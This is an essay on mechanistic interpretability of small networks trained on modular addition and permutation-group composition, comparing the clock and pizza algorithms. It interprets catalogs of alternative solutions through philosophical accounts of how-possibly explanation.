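# Catalogs of alternative neural network solutions as how-possibly explanations

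## Background: networks, tasks and lists of solutions

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output, and it isn't obvious from the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the method by studying the insides of trained networks. For a few small mathematical tasks, they have found more than one. These methods form a catalog, a list of different algorithms that networks use, or could use, to do one task. Each algorithm is an entry. When applied to a network that nobody has examined, an entry is what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the network could work that leaves open whether it does work that way.

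### Inside a small network

A good example is the transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Its input is the first number, the second number and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 starts as a label that carries no information about size or order. An embedding table, whose entries are set by training, turns each label into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. Attention then moves information between positions. Each of four "heads" forms a weighted average of information from the three positions, with weights that depend on the input.

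The result goes to a hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A last set of weights turns the 512 results into 113 logits, one score per possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the layers would amount to a single weighted sum. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that group tasks are not linearly separable, so a single weighted sum cannot solve them.

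Some of the networks in this literature have no attention at all. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, write the whole of theirs in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

score(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[ lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) ]

Here x and y are the inputs, z is a candidate answer, c(z) is a constant for that answer, and i indexes the hidden units. Each unit has one number for every possible x and another for every possible y. It adds the numbers for the given x and y, replaces a negative sum with zero, and raises or lowers the score of each candidate z by a multiple of the result.

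Training starts from random weights, measures the error on the examples (the loss) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, repeating this many thousands of times. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Their network soon got the training pairs right but still failed on the others. Accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. If one checks only the training examples, a network that has memorized them can look the same for a long time as one that has learned a general method.

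### What a seed fixes

A computer generates its "random" choices from a single number, the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same choices. In a training run, these are mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. In the modular-addition experiments of *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), two runs with the same seed started from identical weights and trained on identical batches of examples. They diverged only because they had different settings for weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. Studies differ in which choices the seed controls. In these experiments, the split into training and test pairs was the same in every run, regardless of the seed.

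Changing only the seed, while keeping the task, the data and the size of the network the same, can still produce different weights, because more than one set of weights can achieve a perfect score. Some of these differences are trivial. Swapping two hidden units in the formula above, along with all their weights, leaves every score the same because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. The more interesting differences go beyond relabeling. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) calls the general problem underdetermination, meaning that training constrains which output the network gives for each input, but generally not how it computes that output.

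### Function, algorithm, implementation

Marr's three levels of analysis can help specify which differences between solutions count. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The first level is what the register computes, which is addition, and the facts of addition are the same in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. The second is the algorithm it uses, such as adding the lowest digits first and carrying. The third is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI systems, with weights and units as the hardware.

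In arithmetic modulo 12, 8 + 6 = 2, just as six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. One machine for such sums stores a table with a cell for each of the 144 pairs of hours. To add 8 and 6, it reads the 2 in row 8, column 6. With different entries, the same table could serve any other rule for combining two hours. A second machine turns a clock hand 30 degrees for each hour. The 8 puts the hand at 240 degrees, and the 6 turns it another 180. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2.

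The machines give the same output for all 144 pairs, so they compute the same function, but they use different algorithms. The second algorithm can also be implemented in several ways, such as with a brass hand on a dial or a network that stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using trigonometry.

Damage reveals the difference between the table and the hand. Erasing one cell of the table makes one sum fail, but if the hand slips by 30 degrees, every sum is off by one. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. A table with blank cells has no answer for the missing pairs, whereas the hand can add a new pair without any new parts.

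Actual networks can combine the two approaches. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that the embeddings of their networks were memorized lookup tables that converted each input into a matrix. The hidden layer then combined the matrices by a general procedure. Each table therefore had one entry per input, far fewer than one per pair of inputs.

The line between algorithm and implementation is also less firm than in the cash register example. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the example of breadth-first search, a way of exploring a web of connected points one layer at a time. Programmers can build it on a linked list or on a queue, and though the machine code differs a good deal, people still call it one algorithm. The number of entries in a catalog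 depends partly on where one draws this line.

### Two test tasks

Most of the catalogs concern modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, or the more general task of group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must change nothing, and every element must have another that undoes it. Reorderings of objects form a group. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four objects in the order 1 2 3 4. Swapping the first and third gives 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the whole row gives 4 1 2 3. The network's task is to name the single reordering that has the same effect as both steps. Doing the steps in the other order gives 2 3 4 1, so order matters here, unlike in addition.

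The 120 reorderings of five objects form the group S₅. Modular addition is the special case of group composition in which the group is cyclic. Chughtai and colleagues point out, for example, that adding modulo 113 is composition in the cyclic group of 113 elements.

Researchers use these two tasks, neither of which requires a neural network, because the rules are exact and the inputs are few. There are 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 and 14,400 for S₅, so a researcher can test a network on all of them, and a score of 100 percent means it is correct on every possible input. Wu and colleagues call this the brute-force check and note that it is infeasible in any real-world setting because there are too many inputs to enumerate.

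The mathematics of both tasks is also old and well understood, so researchers have candidate algorithms before they examine any weights. I think this is useful but risky in any field, because people who know a beautiful theorem are apt to think they have found it in what they study.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn against "just-so" stories, which are tidy algorithms with no connection to the internal workings of the model they are meant to explain.

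### Two ways to test an account

Ablation means removing or blanking part of a network to see what depends on it. Nanda and colleagues traced their network's answers to ten combinations of hidden-unit values. The loss fell by half when they kept those ten and deleted everything else the hidden layer passed on. When they deleted only the ten, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

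An interchange intervention copies an internal state from a network's run on one input into its run on another, to test whether the state plays the role that an algorithm assigns to it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the example of a network that adds three numbers, and hypothesize that it stores the sum of the first two at a particular location. If they are right, copying the state at that location from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

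Researchers can use these tools to check whether networks with equal scores are alike inside, and often they are not. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on S₅ from 50 seeds, with the same data and architecture. The networks differed in which matrices they used to represent the reorderings and in how many sets of matrices they used. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. He and colleagues then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

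Neither finding shows by itself that the networks run different algorithms. Two networks could run the same algorithm even if one spreads the intermediate result over two units and the other over four, and Chughtai and colleagues thought all their networks followed one general algorithm with different components.

### The unopened network and the two kinds of list

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 without error, and nobody has looked inside it. Researchers have described several algorithms for this task. What do we learn about this network from knowing those algorithms?

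More tests of its answers may not help. He and colleagues built two small systems, one with signals that loop back and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same law at a chosen delay. Trials that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording from a single interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Logits can reveal more than answers alone, since two networks may give the same answer every time while scoring the rejected candidates differently, but outsiders cannot always see the logits.

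The value of a list of solutions depends on how it came about. Some lists collect alternatives found in different networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. They concluded that the first adds angles on a circle (the clock algorithm) and the second averages two points on it (the pizza algorithm). Each entry can be true of its own network, and either could be true of a third. Knowing how the third network is built may change how likely each one is. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) cites reports of multiple learned mechanisms for other tasks too, namely counting and keeping track of a changing state.

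Other lists collect rival accounts of the same network. Stander and colleagues rebuilt the setup of Chughtai and colleagues for S₅, studied the same model, and came to a different conclusion about its algorithm. A second account of this kind is not evidence of a second way to do the task, because an account may be wrong or both may be partly right. Further work does not always reduce such a list to one entry. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a systematic study by Méloux and colleagues in which a single network had several error-free circuits (subnetworks that reproduce its behavior), several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network causally. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the model.

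It is easy to confuse the two kinds. McCracken and colleagues, in their history of the subject, cite both as reasons why the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on related tasks converge on similar solutions, had come to look untenable. The clock and the pizza count against the hypothesis if they really are two algorithms. The disagreement over S₅ counts for or against it only once someone has settled which account of those networks is right.

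## What a how-possibly explanation is

A researcher who knows several algorithms for addition modulo 113 knows several ways a network whose internals they haven't examined could work. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such knowledge explains anything. The debate was first about the writing of history and later about biology, and participants have not always meant the same thing by "how-possibly".

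### A complete answer to its own question

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. In the basic form of this theory, an explanation shows that the event had to happen. William Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, objected that historians often explain events without showing that they had to happen.

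The main example is a baseball game on the radio. The announcer says that a long fly ball is going to hit high up on the centre-field fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high can't work out how. The spectators can see a high platform for the scorekeeper at the back of the field, and they saw the fielder run up its ladder. Once the listeners hear about the ladder, they understand how the catch was possible, even though the ladder doesn't show that the fielder had to catch the ball and has nothing to do with anyone's motives. A generalization about how often fielders catch such balls wouldn't help them.

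On Dray's analysis, the listeners accept that the catch happened because they trust the announcer, but what they know about fences and fielders seems to rule it out. A how-possibly explanation removes that obstacle and shows that the event "need not have caused surprise". A "why" explanation instead rebuts the presumption that the event need not have happened. Dray found the same pattern in history. In 1640 the king's Privy Council decided to dissolve the Short Parliament, although the powerful Earl of Strafford opposed it. One historian's explanation is that Strafford arrived late at the meeting.

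Ladders and late arrivals can completely answer the question of how something could have happened, even though neither was enough to bring about the result. Objecting that they are only fragments of an explanation because they aren't sufficient conditions changes the question. Dray did concede that after hearing how something could have happened, one can always go on to ask why it did, whereas someone who has a full answer to "why" can only ask for more detail. According to Cuffaro's *How-Possibly Explanations in Quantum Computer Science* (2015), Hempel later granted that such answers explain in some sense, but thought that the questioner would not be fully satisfied until hearing why the event was necessary.

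In the baseball case, the fielder really did climb the ladder. "Possibly" here describes the question and doesn't imply any doubt about the answer. Most later authors use "how-possibly explanation" differently, for an account that may be false of the case at hand, and this difference explains some of the disagreement.

Dray also set aside questions about method, such as how to change a tyre on a Morris Minor. A description of an algorithm, by itself, answers a question of this kind. It becomes a how-possibly explanation in the original sense only for someone who had a reason to think the thing couldn't be done. Addition modulo 113 gives such a reason, because the number after 112 is 0, and it is hard to see how weighted sums and ReLU units could produce that jump. It is easier to see if training places the numbers around a circle, because a full turn leads back to the start.

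### An unfinished how-actually explanation

The opposing view became prominent through Robert Brandon's 1990 work on adaptation in evolutionary biology. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson 2018) lists the five kinds of evidence that Brandon said a complete explanation of an adaptation needs. Biologists must show that selection acted on the trait, give an ecological reason for that selection, and show that offspring inherit the trait. They also need to know the population's structure, such as how genes flow within it, and which form of the trait came first. An account with only some of this support is a how-possibly explanation. As evidence comes in, it moves along a continuum until biologists count it as how-actually, even if the account itself stays the same.

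An explanation can also be incomplete because parts of it are missing. Pearson notes that most of the examples David Resnik collected from biology in 1991 are missing some of the explanatory factors, rather than evidence for them. Both gaps occur in explanations of neural networks. One researcher may have a full algorithm but no tests of it, while another has a well-tested account of the embedding table but does not know what the hidden layer does with the embeddings. More evidence would help the first researcher, but the second needs to explain more of the network. Resnik still thought how-possibly explanations were useful, because they show what to investigate next.

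In 2006, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg cited the asymmetry between "how" and "why" that Dray had conceded as evidence that how-possibly explanations are less complete. Rosenberg judges an answer against the fullest account anyone could give, whereas Dray judges it against the question asked. The difference matters little to someone who wants to know how a particular network works, because an untested algorithm is an inadequate answer by either standard.

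Philosophers who hold that explaining something in biology or neuroscience means describing its mechanism turned the contrast into a scale. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, distinguished descriptions of how a mechanism possibly, plausibly or actually works. Craver developed the scale further in later work, including the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about the mechanism's parts and what they do. A how-plausibly model also fits what researchers already know about the parts and their organization, and a how-actually model describes the parts and activities that in fact produce the phenomenon. Craver did not accept how-possibly models as adequate explanations, and required an explanation to be correct in detail as well as in outline.

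Suppose a researcher knows only that a network adds modulo 113 without error. The clock algorithm, which adds angles on a circle, is then a how-possibly model of that network. If the researcher finds that the embedding table places the numbers on circles, the model becomes how-plausible. But the pizza algorithm, which averages two points on the circle, also fits that finding. Two incompatible entries can therefore both reach the middle of the scale for one network, and the researcher would need more evidence to choose between them.

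### Three replies

Patrick Forber returned in 2010 to the view that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in kind. As Cuffaro describes Forber's position, explaining how-possibly is a formal inquiry that uses mathematics or simulation to work out which routes lead from a fixed set of background assumptions to the outcome. Explaining how-actually is an empirical inquiry into which of those routes actually produced the outcome. A person can finish the first inquiry without starting the second.

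Forber also distinguished global how-possibly explanations, which use highly idealized assumptions, from local ones, which add what biologists know about a real population. For networks, a global question would be whether one hidden layer of ReLU units can add modulo any number. A local question would be whether a particular network, with its 512 hidden units and its training procedure, can do it in a particular way. A construction that needs 2,000 units answers the global question but is irrelevant to the local one. Forber thought this work also matters for testing, because it helps determine which hypotheses are genuine rivals.

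Thomas Reydon objected that a purely formal model explains nothing because it has no identifiable phenomenon to explain. This objection has some force against an algorithm that exists only on paper, but less once there is a network with a known score, because there is then something definite to explain.

The second reply is that, contrary to Craver, more detail does not bring an explanation closer to being how-actual. In semi-arid regions such as southwest Niger, vegetation grows in regular stripes known as tiger bush. The stripes appear with many kinds of plants and soils, and uneven ground does not cause them. Several idealized simulations produce similar patterns. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, argued that we have to ask how abstractly scientists are framing the phenomenon they want to explain. The more abstractly they specify the mechanism, the easier it is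 to establish that it is the one at work, because a more detailed version leaves more room for error. An abstract how-actually explanation can therefore include a detailed how-possibly one.

An explanation of a network can be how-actually at one level of detail and how-possibly at a finer one. Tests might show that a network places the inputs on a circle and combines the two points, but not whether it adds the angles (the clock algorithm) or takes the midpoint. The statement about the circle would then be a how-actually explanation, while "it runs the clock algorithm" would still be how-possibly. A researcher who reports only "we know how this network adds" leaves out the level of detail at which this is true.

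Cuffaro goes further and argues that in computer science there may be little left to ask after the how-possibly question. The example is a race between two programs that sort numbers. SelectionSort scans the list for the smallest number, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the rest. Sorting n numbers this way takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand numbers. MergeSort sorts smaller pieces and merges them. Its running time grows in proportion to n log n, or roughly 10,000 steps for a thousand numbers. MergeSort finishes first because each program's code describes a space of possible paths from input to output, and MergeSort's space contains shorter ones. Recording the state of both machines after every step would show exactly what happened in this race, but without the alternatives in the code, it would do little more than restate that one program took fewer steps.

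Cuffaro's conclusion depends on knowing which program is running. Somebody wrote the sorting programs and can read the code, whereas a trained network's algorithm is in doubt. The paper's main case, quantum computing, is closer to the trained network. Physicists and computer scientists have offered rival explanations of why quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than any known method on ordinary computers. Lance Fortnow points to interference, through which bad computation paths cancel one another. Artur Ekert and Richard Jozsa point to entanglement, which gives the machine a far larger space of states. Cuffaro calls both potential how-possibly explanations and expects further research to decide between them. So even on this view, having two good candidates leaves a substantial question open, though once the right candidate is known, the explanation doesn't need a step-by-step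 record.

### Three distinctions about possibility

Explaining how something is possible takes more than showing that it is possible. The radio announcer's report that a fielder caught a ball twenty feet up shows that such a catch is possible, but the listeners still can't picture how. *How to Explain How-Possibly* calls this "imaginative frustration". A how-possibly explanation must relieve it and also be a potential explanation of why the thing is actually so.

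A perfect score on every pair of inputs proves that a network of that build can add modulo 113, but it gives no idea of how. Representing the numbers as angles on a circle does give an idea. Some constructed solutions would also fail to count as how-possibly explanations. If a computer search found a set of working weights that nobody could follow, the weights would prove that the task is possible without explaining how. The clock and pizza algorithms both make it possible to imagine how a network could do the task, so the feeling of having understood isn't evidence of which one a network uses.

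A second distinction is between what is possible for all we know and what is objectively possible. Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff wrote a 2024 paper on this distinction. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, writes a how-actually explanation as "p because q" and a how-possibly explanation as "possibly (p because q)". For example, p could be that a network adds correctly and q that it adds angles. The how-possibly claim can be true when the how-actually claim is false, and whether it is true depends on the sense of "possibly".

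In early 2021 some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. For all doctors knew, the cause could have been the virus used to deliver the vaccine, an additive or the production process. Later evidence pointed to the delivery virus. Verreault-Julien argues that the less people know about such cases, the fewer explanations they can rule out. A layperson would therefore have had more possible explanations than the doctors, which would be an advantage if every possibility of this kind were valuable.

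With networks, something can be possible in either sense without being possible in the other. A perfect score on unseen pairs shows that a network hasn't merely memorized its training pairs, although memorizing remains objectively possible for a network of that build. For all a beginner knows, a network with no nonlinear function could learn the task, but this is mathematically impossible.

Objective possibility can be weaker or stronger. If a researcher writes down weights that perform addition correctly, this shows that the architecture can hold that solution, but not that training would ever reach those weights from a random start. A catalog that mixes these two kinds of possibility can make the range of likely solutions look wider than it is.

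Verreault-Julien's own cases use a network as a tool for studying something else. One network learned from experiments how quickly people spot colored targets, then predicted this for more than 16 million colors. Its makers used the predictions to suggest that tigers are orange because orange is good camouflage against animals that see red as green. Not knowing how the network reaches its predictions weakens that explanation. Verreault-Julien's first remedy is what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls functional transparency, which means knowing which algorithm a system runs, even without knowing how the code implements it or what happened in a given run. In the catalog literature, the network is itself the object of study, and an entry that has passed its tests would provide this kind of transparency.

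In *Elucidating and embedding*, Reinhard (2025) uses two cases from research on the origin of life to distinguish two uses of possibilities in explanation. An elucidating explanation specifies a possible process and demonstrates it. An embedding explanation shows how the thing under study fits into a suitably constrained space of possibilities. Reinhard thinks this distinction accounts for scientific practice better than sorting explanations by type of possibility, as Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff do.

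The machines for adding hours illustrate the difference between elucidating and embedding. Describing the turning hand elucidates one way of adding. Comparing it with the lookup table, as one of the ways a machine could do these sums, embeds it. Similarly, a single catalog entry elucidates one solution, and the whole catalog can embed that solution provided its makers state the constraints, such as the architecture and the required accuracy. A list of whatever researchers happened to find is a sample from the space of possible solutions and may miss large regions of it.

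### The three roles of an entry

A catalog entry can be a solution that somebody constructed without finding it in a trained network, the actual explanation of the network in which researchers found it, or a candidate explanation for a network that nobody has examined. The same algorithm can play all three roles at once, for different networks, and each position gives a different verdict on each role.

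| Position | Constructed solution | Explanation of the network it came from | Candidate for an unexamined network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dray | Complete for anyone who had reason to think such a network couldn't do the task | Complete as an answer to "how could it?", like the ladder | Answers "how could it?" if the algorithm fits the build, but not "how does it?" |
| Brandon | Speculative, at the low end of the continuum | How-actually once the evidence suffices | Unfinished until tests on this network support it |
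| Machamer and colleagues; Craver | A loosely constrained conjecture | How-actually; Craver also wants the details right | How-possibly, or how-plausibly if it fits the known facts |
| Forber | A finished piece of formal inquiry | The result of a separate, empirical inquiry | A genuine rival for tests to separate, if the build allows it |
| Bokulich | How-possibly at every level of detail | How-actually down to the level the evidence reaches | How-possibly, with the broad version easier to establish |
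| Cuffaro | Explains what the algorithm could do and at what cost | Leaves little to ask about its performance | Leaves open which algorithm is running |

Verdicts differ most on constructed solutions, and Pearson offers a historical parallel that favors the more generous ones. In 1874 the embryologist Wilhelm His published models of how animal bodies take shape. Slitting a rubber tube along part of its length and bending it produced the same spindle-shaped gap that appears in the developing nervous system. Nobody bends an embryo by hand, so the models could hardly list the actual causes. Pearson reads them as an answer to the biologist Ernst Haeckel, who thought mechanical principles were useless for explaining development. For an audience that agreed with Haeckel, the tubes were a complete explanation of how a mechanical approach could succeed.

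Hand-built weights can be read the same way. The researcher set them, just as His bent the tube himself, so they are not evidence of what training produces. They can still refute the belief that a network with a certain architecture cannot use a certain method. Their value as an explanation then depends on whether anyone had reason to hold that belief, and for a small network and an easy task, perhaps nobody did.

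An entry doesn't qualify for the second role just because researchers obtained it by studying a network. An account that turns out to be wrong about its own network, as may have happened in the dispute over S₅, might still describe a way some other network could work. An account can also be correct but incomplete. Johannes Persson's *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2012) allows for this. In Cuffaro's summary, one of its three varieties establishes that a certain mechanism did produce the outcome, without filling in all the details. An account that correctly identifies rotation on a circle, but doesn't explain what a third of the hidden units are doing, would be of this variety. Brandon's continuum has no natural place for such an account, because the evidence for the part it covers may be excellent.

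Under all of these positions, a catalog entry alone does not show how an unexamined network works. The positions differ on the entry's value before the network is examined. If a how-possibly explanation is an unfinished how-actually one, the entry is mainly a lead, and it loses most of its value for this network if tests rule it out. For Forber, the formal result keeps its value even then, because the algorithm is still a way such a network could have done the task and an alternative that any other explanation had to improve on.

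## Modular addition: the clock, the pizza and other solutions

By the end of 2024, the catalog for modular addition had two algorithms that researchers had worked out from trained networks, the clock and the pizza. It also had a few sets of weights that people had derived on paper, and many trained networks whose methods nobody had described. The clock and the pizza both begin by placing the numbers on a circle and end by comparing an angle with each candidate answer, but they differ in how they get from two points to one angle.

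### The clock

Nanda and colleagues called this algorithm Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later called it the clock. Let p be the number one divides by, choose a whole number k (the frequency), and let w = 2πk/p. The embedding table places each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. If k is 1, the numbers go round in their usual order, as on a clock face. If k is 5, each number is five places further round than the one before it.

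The network then finds the point for a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term is the product of a quantity that depends on a and one that depends on b. A weighted sum can't compute such products, but attention can, because its weights depend on the input and multiply the information it moves. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four attention heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines, and the hidden layer computed the rest.

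The last step gives each candidate answer c its logit:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

The output weights can store cos wc and sin wc because neither depends on the input, so this step is only a weighted sum. The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

An example is 8 + 6 on a clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1. The 8 is at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and the 6 is at 180 degrees, the point (−1, 0). The two identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The logit of 2 is 1, the logits of 1 and 3 are 0.87, and the logit of 8, opposite 2, is −1.

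With a larger p, a single circle separates the answers poorly. For p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the two answers next to it each score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their logits. Different wrong answers score high on different circles. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 places make 112, one short of a full turn. On the circle with k = 35, it scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

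A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues substituted this formula for the actual logits, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The ten combinations of hidden-unit values that carried the network's answers were one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Deleting any of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, but deleting other frequencies did not. These results are strong evidence for the circles and the final formula, but weaker evidence for the multiplication, because a network could compute the same logits in more than one way.

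### The pizza

If a researcher holds attention constant, the attention weights no longer depend on the input, so attention can add the two numbers' vectors but can't multiply them. A network that Zhong and colleagues built this way still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles. They propose that the network computes the answer from the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle.

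For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies 0.87 from the center at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

The doubling is needed because the midpoint's direction is half of the sum, or half of the sum plus 180 degrees. For example, the pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint is at 30 degrees, directly opposite the midpoint of 8 and 6. Doubling sends both directions to 60 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one straight line through the center. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, so twelve answers divide it into 24 slices, hence the name "pizza".

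ReLU units can double an angle approximately, because they can compute absolute values: |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The useful fact is that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, distance r from the center and direction t, then

|x| − |y| ≈ r · cos 2t

( |x+y| − |x−y| ) / √2 ≈ r · sin 2t

For 8 + 6, the two expressions come to 0.32 and 0.61, a point in the direction of 62.6 degrees. The exact value is 60, but 2 is still by far the nearest hour. From here on, the pizza proceeds like the clock, and the logit of a candidate c is approximately

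|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor is the distance r between the midpoint and the center, and the second is the clock's formula. Since r is the same for every candidate, on a single circle it never changes which answer has the highest score. But that answer's lead over the others shrinks with r as the two numbers move toward opposite sides of the circle.

### Numbers on opposite sides

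On the clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. The correct answers are 8, 10 and 0, but all three pairs have the same midpoint, the center, which has no direction to double. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59 and k = 1, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint 0.027 from the center, where small errors can easily change the answer.

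Several circles with different frequencies largely solve this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are 26 apart nearly cancel on the circle with frequency 17, where the midpoint is again 0.027 from the center. On the other two circles the distances are 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still identify the answer from those circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, the network got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. The network with ordinary attention still got 100 percent with three circles.

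They also found a more specific remedy, which they named the accompanying pizza. It uses an extra circle on which every angle is twice as large. On the clock face, 1 moves to 60 degrees and 7 moves to 420, which is also 60, so the two numbers now coincide. The point opposite them is at 240 degrees, the position of 8, which is the correct answer. For 2 and 8, the doubled angles coincide at 120 degrees, and the opposite point is at 300, the position of 10. The contribution to the logit is

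−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c)

When a and b are opposite, cos w(a−b) is −1 and the contribution favors the right answer. When they are close together, it counts against the right answer, so an accompanying pizza does not work alone. In the trained network, the three accompanying circles by themselves were 16.7 percent accurate, and removing them lowered the network's accuracy only to 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggested that these circles form early in training, when the main circles are still unreliable, and that weight decay then shrinks them. Consistent with this, removing such a circle after 600 passes through the data in a constant-attention run lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent.

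### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements for telling the algorithms apart without fully reverse-engineering the network. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two input vectors. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, one calculates how fast c's logit changes with each coordinate of a's vector and of b's vector, which gives two lists of rates. The cosine similarity of the lists is 1 if the two vectors affect the logit in the same way, and the metric averages this value over a sample of cases. The lists generally differ under the clock formula, because the effect of changing a's vector depends on b's, but they agree under the pizza formula, because only the sum of the two vectors matters.

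The constant-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37 percent, and the network with ordinary attention had 33.36 percent. The high value rules out the clock as Zhong and colleagues define it. It is much weaker evidence for the pizza specifically, because a network with constant attention adds the two vectors before its first nonlinear step, so almost any algorithm it could learn would be nearly symmetric.

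Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It lies between 0 and 1. It is near 0 if the difference between the inputs determines the correct logit, as the pizza's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| implies, and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues placed typical pizzas between 0 and 0.4 and typical clocks between 0.4 and 1, and treated this metric as decisive for identifying a pizza.

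A high value is harder to interpret than a low one. In a perfect clock, every correct logit would be the same, so the metric would have no variation to divide up. The ordinary network's correct logits did vary, and after Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula doesn't predict. They conjectured that the network adds the angles almost without error but reads off the answer imperfectly. A score of 0.85 therefore shows that the pizza's characteristic pattern is largely missing, but doesn't quite show that the network uses the clock.

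The third piece of evidence is a direct comparison of the formulas. Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time and calculated how much of the variance in all its logits each formula explained. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent on each of the three circles, and the clock formula about 75 percent. Because the formulas share the factor cos w(a+b−c), the clock formula would explain about 81 percent of the variance even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, so the 75 percent doesn't mean that the network was three-quarters clock. The comparison clearly favors the pizza, but it applies to a network reduced to a single circle.

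### From pizza to clock, and networks that fit neither

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with a blend of ordinary and constant attention. They called the share of ordinary attention the attention rate. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with a low rate mostly looked like pizzas and those with a high rate like clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. They suggested that this is because extra width makes the layers outside attention more capable, and those layers favor the pizza.

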